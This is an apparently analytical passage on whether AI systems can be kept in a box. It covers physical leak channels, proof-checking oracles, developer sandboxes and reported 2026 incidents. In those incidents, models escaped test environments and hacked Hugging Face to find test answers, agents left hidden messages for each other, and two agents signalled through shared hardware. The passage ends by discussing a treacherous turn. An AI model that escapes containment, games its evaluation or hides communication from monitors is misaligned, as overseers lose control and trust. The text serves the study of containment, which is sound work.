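Designers would face these difficulties only if someone were willing to build a sealed box and keep it sealed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody will be, for reasons that have little to do with physics. Their argument appears in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

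### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could isolate an AI by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. They call the buried machine "safe, but useless", because an AI that can't affect the world can't do what companies build AI to do, such as cure cancer or invent things.

Operators have to open a channel to a boxed AI to get any use out of it. Suppose that only one person, Alice, may talk to the AI, and that she wants technology no human could have designed. She will have to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. Critics of boxing argue that the AI can then act in the physical world through her.

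This differs from the older argument that an AI could talk its gatekeeper into releasing it. Even if Alice is loyal and never releases the AI, the work she was hired to do already gives it a way out. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't expect her to catch the problem by inspecting each invention first. They compare such an inspection to working out what an alien machine does when its makers have a strong incentive to trick you.

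Chalmers had earlier objected to leakproof simulations because even watching one lets information out. That objection applies to people who only want to study an AI, and the dilemma about Alice to people who want to use it.

The remark about concrete limits the physical argument. If some usable effect escaped from every possible box, the buried computers would be dangerous too. Yet Yudkowsky, who had warned that circuits might act as a radio, says they would be safe. He and Soares offer no calculation, but for heat a rough one supports them. When a temperature rises and falls with period P, the swing shrinks as it passes through a thickness L of material by a factor of about

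e^(L√(π/αP))

where α, the thermal diffusivity, is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second for concrete. Twelve metres would weaken a daily cycle about 10³¹ times. A yearly cycle would shrink only about 44 times, so the concrete is a much better barrier to fast signals than to very slow ones. The computers would also need electricity, and a power cable through the concrete would need its own analysis. Designers can measure and limit both effects, though, and probably few people would object to a box that could send out only a handful of bits in a lifetime.

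So the physical argument has to be about boxes that somebody would actually use, and in most of those the output that the operators ask for is more dangerous than any leak. An operator who reads 500 words a day receives about 180,000 words a year and intends to act on them. The shielded emission of 0.014 bits per second could carry about 10,000 words in that time, and there might be nobody to receive them. The leak's one advantage for the system is that nobody inspects it.

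### Outputs that people can check

The dilemma is less severe when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Formal proofs are the clearest case. If the program that checks them is correct, it won't accept a proof of a false theorem, however clever or hostile the boxed system is. Checking a proof also doesn't require anyone to carry out instructions they don't understand. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to call such proofs useless.

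The system could still send hidden information through a proof, because most theorems have many proofs. If a long proof has 1,000 places where either of two steps would work, the system's choices could carry 1,000 hidden bits. The operators can avoid this by keeping the proof inside and releasing only the checker's verdict, at a time fixed in advance so that the delay carries no information. Each question then releases at most one bit, though people would learn that the theorem is true without learning why. This arrangement is close to the provability oracle that Yudkowsky used as his threshold for worrying about a system's options.

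Leaks become important again in this design, because ten verdicts a day amount to at most ten bits, while the shielded emission could carry about 1,200 bits in the same day. An overlooked physical channel hardly matters to Alice's employer, who already lets out pages of text, but it is a serious problem for operators who rely on having reduced the intended output to almost nothing. The physical argument is therefore most relevant to the designs that best address the dilemma.

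Such a box has few uses. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that a drug is safe in people. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger case about cancer cures than about theorems.

They also have little bearing on boxes for testing, which Babcock and colleagues had in mind. Researchers can learn a lot about an AI by testing it, without building anything it designed. Yampolskiy groups restricted environments with off switches and tripwires as methods that limit what an AI can do rather than what it is motivated to do. He reports general agreement that these are "at best temporary safety measures", which is a serious objection to permanent confinement but only a mild one to testing.

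### How developers run their models

Yudkowsky and Soares think the debate has become "rather quaint", because AI companies routinely connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. They add that a company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* largely supports the first part. The company's programming tool, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine and can use the files, the command line and the network. Anthropic writes that coding agents "have limited usefulness" without this access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says that the benefits lost by not using such systems have grown large enough to favour adoption, provided that engineers can limit the damage from a failure.

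Claude Code at first asked the user's permission before risky steps. Users approved about 93 per cent of these requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a software barrier that restricts which files and networks a program can reach, and this cut the number of requests by 84 per cent.

These barriers differ from an AI box in what they enclose. A sandbox normally holds the code that a model has asked to run, often in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. The model runs on AI chips elsewhere and sends its commands to the sandbox over a network. An AI box would enclose the chips that run the model, but in current practice they sit outside the sandbox, in a data centre full of other machines, along with their power supply and cooling. Even a flawless sandbox would therefore not affect the first two premises of the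 physical argument, which concern the chips and what their computation influences.

People also tend to loosen a seal for convenience after they have built it. In Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, Anthropic first ran the software that directs the agent's work inside a virtual machine. The product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so the engineers moved that software outside and ran only code execution inside. Anthropic judged the effect on security minimal. Customers' security teams complained that the isolation that contained Claude also blocked their own software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

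Even the machines that hold a company's most valuable models have network connections. In the conference talk *So you think you can airgap?*, Anthropic engineer Edher (2026) treats a true air gap as impractical for remote research and relies instead on a difference in size. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fill terabytes, while legitimate traffic out of the cluster runs at megabytes per second. At one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. A cap on traffic therefore limits how fast the weights can be stolen, which is the kind of bound a safety case needs. But a page of text would get through the same cap in a few thousandths of a second, so the cap does very little to stop a message.

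### The incident of July 2026

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI models left an environment the company believed was isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this to exposed credentials and software flaws, some of them previously unknown. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards.

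Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that entered three organisations' systems from tests wrongly thought to be offline. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that acted against real people after testers had given them internet access.

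The OpenAI case is good evidence against safety cases that rely on a list of channels. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the setting "a highly isolated environment", and it later said it had tested and validated the sandbox. The operators had left one connection open, to an internal service that supplied software packages, and the models found uses for it that the operators had not foreseen. The list of channels was accurate in that it included this connection, but the operators had underestimated how much could be done with it.

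Anthropic drew a similar lesson from a flaw in Cowork. It had thought of its list of approved internet addresses as a list of safe destinations, but approving an address also permits everything a program can do there. The company also says that more capable models are better at getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down", which is nearly the same claim as premise 4.

Anthropic's own testing incidents had a simpler cause. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the tests knew about the open connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. An operator can evidently be wrong about a seal for months even when the boxed system has done nothing to break it.

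These incidents provide no evidence for the stranger part of the physical argument, since neither company's account mentions sound, heat or radio. OpenAI uses the term "side channels" for the files and web addresses where agents left messages for one another. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the OpenAI models' techniques "mundane" and the escape a classic failure of containment. It says the new element was that an agent had put the steps together without supervision.

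Physically disconnecting the test machines would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so the case, if anything, supports air gaps. But it doesn't show that subtler physical methods of escape would fail. A system that can leave through ordinary software has no reason to try anything harder, so we would expect to see exotic methods, if they work at all, only after people had closed the easy routes.

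The models seem to have been pursuing a better score, much like the evolutionary searches at Sussex, though the break-in did not improve it. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Designers therefore can't assume that a system will leave its box alone merely because it has no interest in the outside world, though much of the writing on boxing imagines a prisoner that wants its freedom.

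### Offline training

In September 2026, the security expert Schneier wrote of containing an AI agent in a virtual machine, "It won't work" (*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). He was introducing an experiment in which an OpenAI model repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The experimenter concluded that such software has too many openings, and that even harmless-looking features, such as a display, add more.

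The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assessed other people's arguments in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* He thought the known incidents might be only "the tip of the iceberg", since outside investigators kept finding more traces of agents on public websites. He was also scathing about how people had responded. An OpenAI team had seen an agent leaving messages in late May, but the company took no action until the agents' traffic crashed a server in July. The problem continued, and the week before his post OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. A better understanding of physics would not have prevented these failures of software and supervision.

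Some experts had already called for more. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), published in July, security specialists said that air-gapped testing might become essential for the models most capable of hacking. Developers have moved part of the way:

- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits to having relied largely on a single layer of defence. By default, its hacking tests should now have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model itself. Before a test begins, the model should try to escape under close supervision.
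- AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run.
- OpenAI will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October.
- The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers to limit permissions, rehearse emergency shutdowns and avoid relying on a model's built-in safeguards.

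OpenAI made the most ambitious of these changes, which its *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls "building an offline world". The company saved and indexed a large number of real web pages so that models can practise searching and browsing without touching the live internet, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. By November it had also arranged for training to stop automatically if a model got online, and for research systems to stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

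This is still not an air gap, because the training site keeps outside connections for logging, measurement and identity checks. Agents in OpenAI's tests found a way out through one of these connections before the company fixed it. The offline world is also made of human web pages, so it fails davidad's condition on inputs just as ordinary training data does.

The same tests produced the closest thing to evidence for the physical argument in these disclosures. 虎嗅网 reports that two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network or shared files, passed messages through hardware they were both using. Most of these tests included hints about where to look or how to encode a message, and the receiving agent was looking for one. Security researchers had also known about this kind of effect for many years, and nothing left the physical machine. Still, the result makes Negozio's assumption that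 boxed systems can't confer look risky wherever they share equipment, and it supports Mickens and colleagues' decision to give the AI its own processor cores.

The response to the incidents also weakens the prediction that developers won't isolate their systems. OpenAI paused some of its training and in August was still holding back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. Anthropic stopped its riskier training for several weeks, and earlier in the year had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Companies will evidently accept the expense of some isolation after a scare, at least for a while. But they are isolating models during training and testing, and they still give customers models with tools and network access.

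This pattern gives a boxed system an easier way out than using fans or radio waves. It could behave well until its developers release it and then pursue its own goals, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Better containment would not prevent this. It would only give the developers more time to find out what the system intends, if their tests can reveal it.
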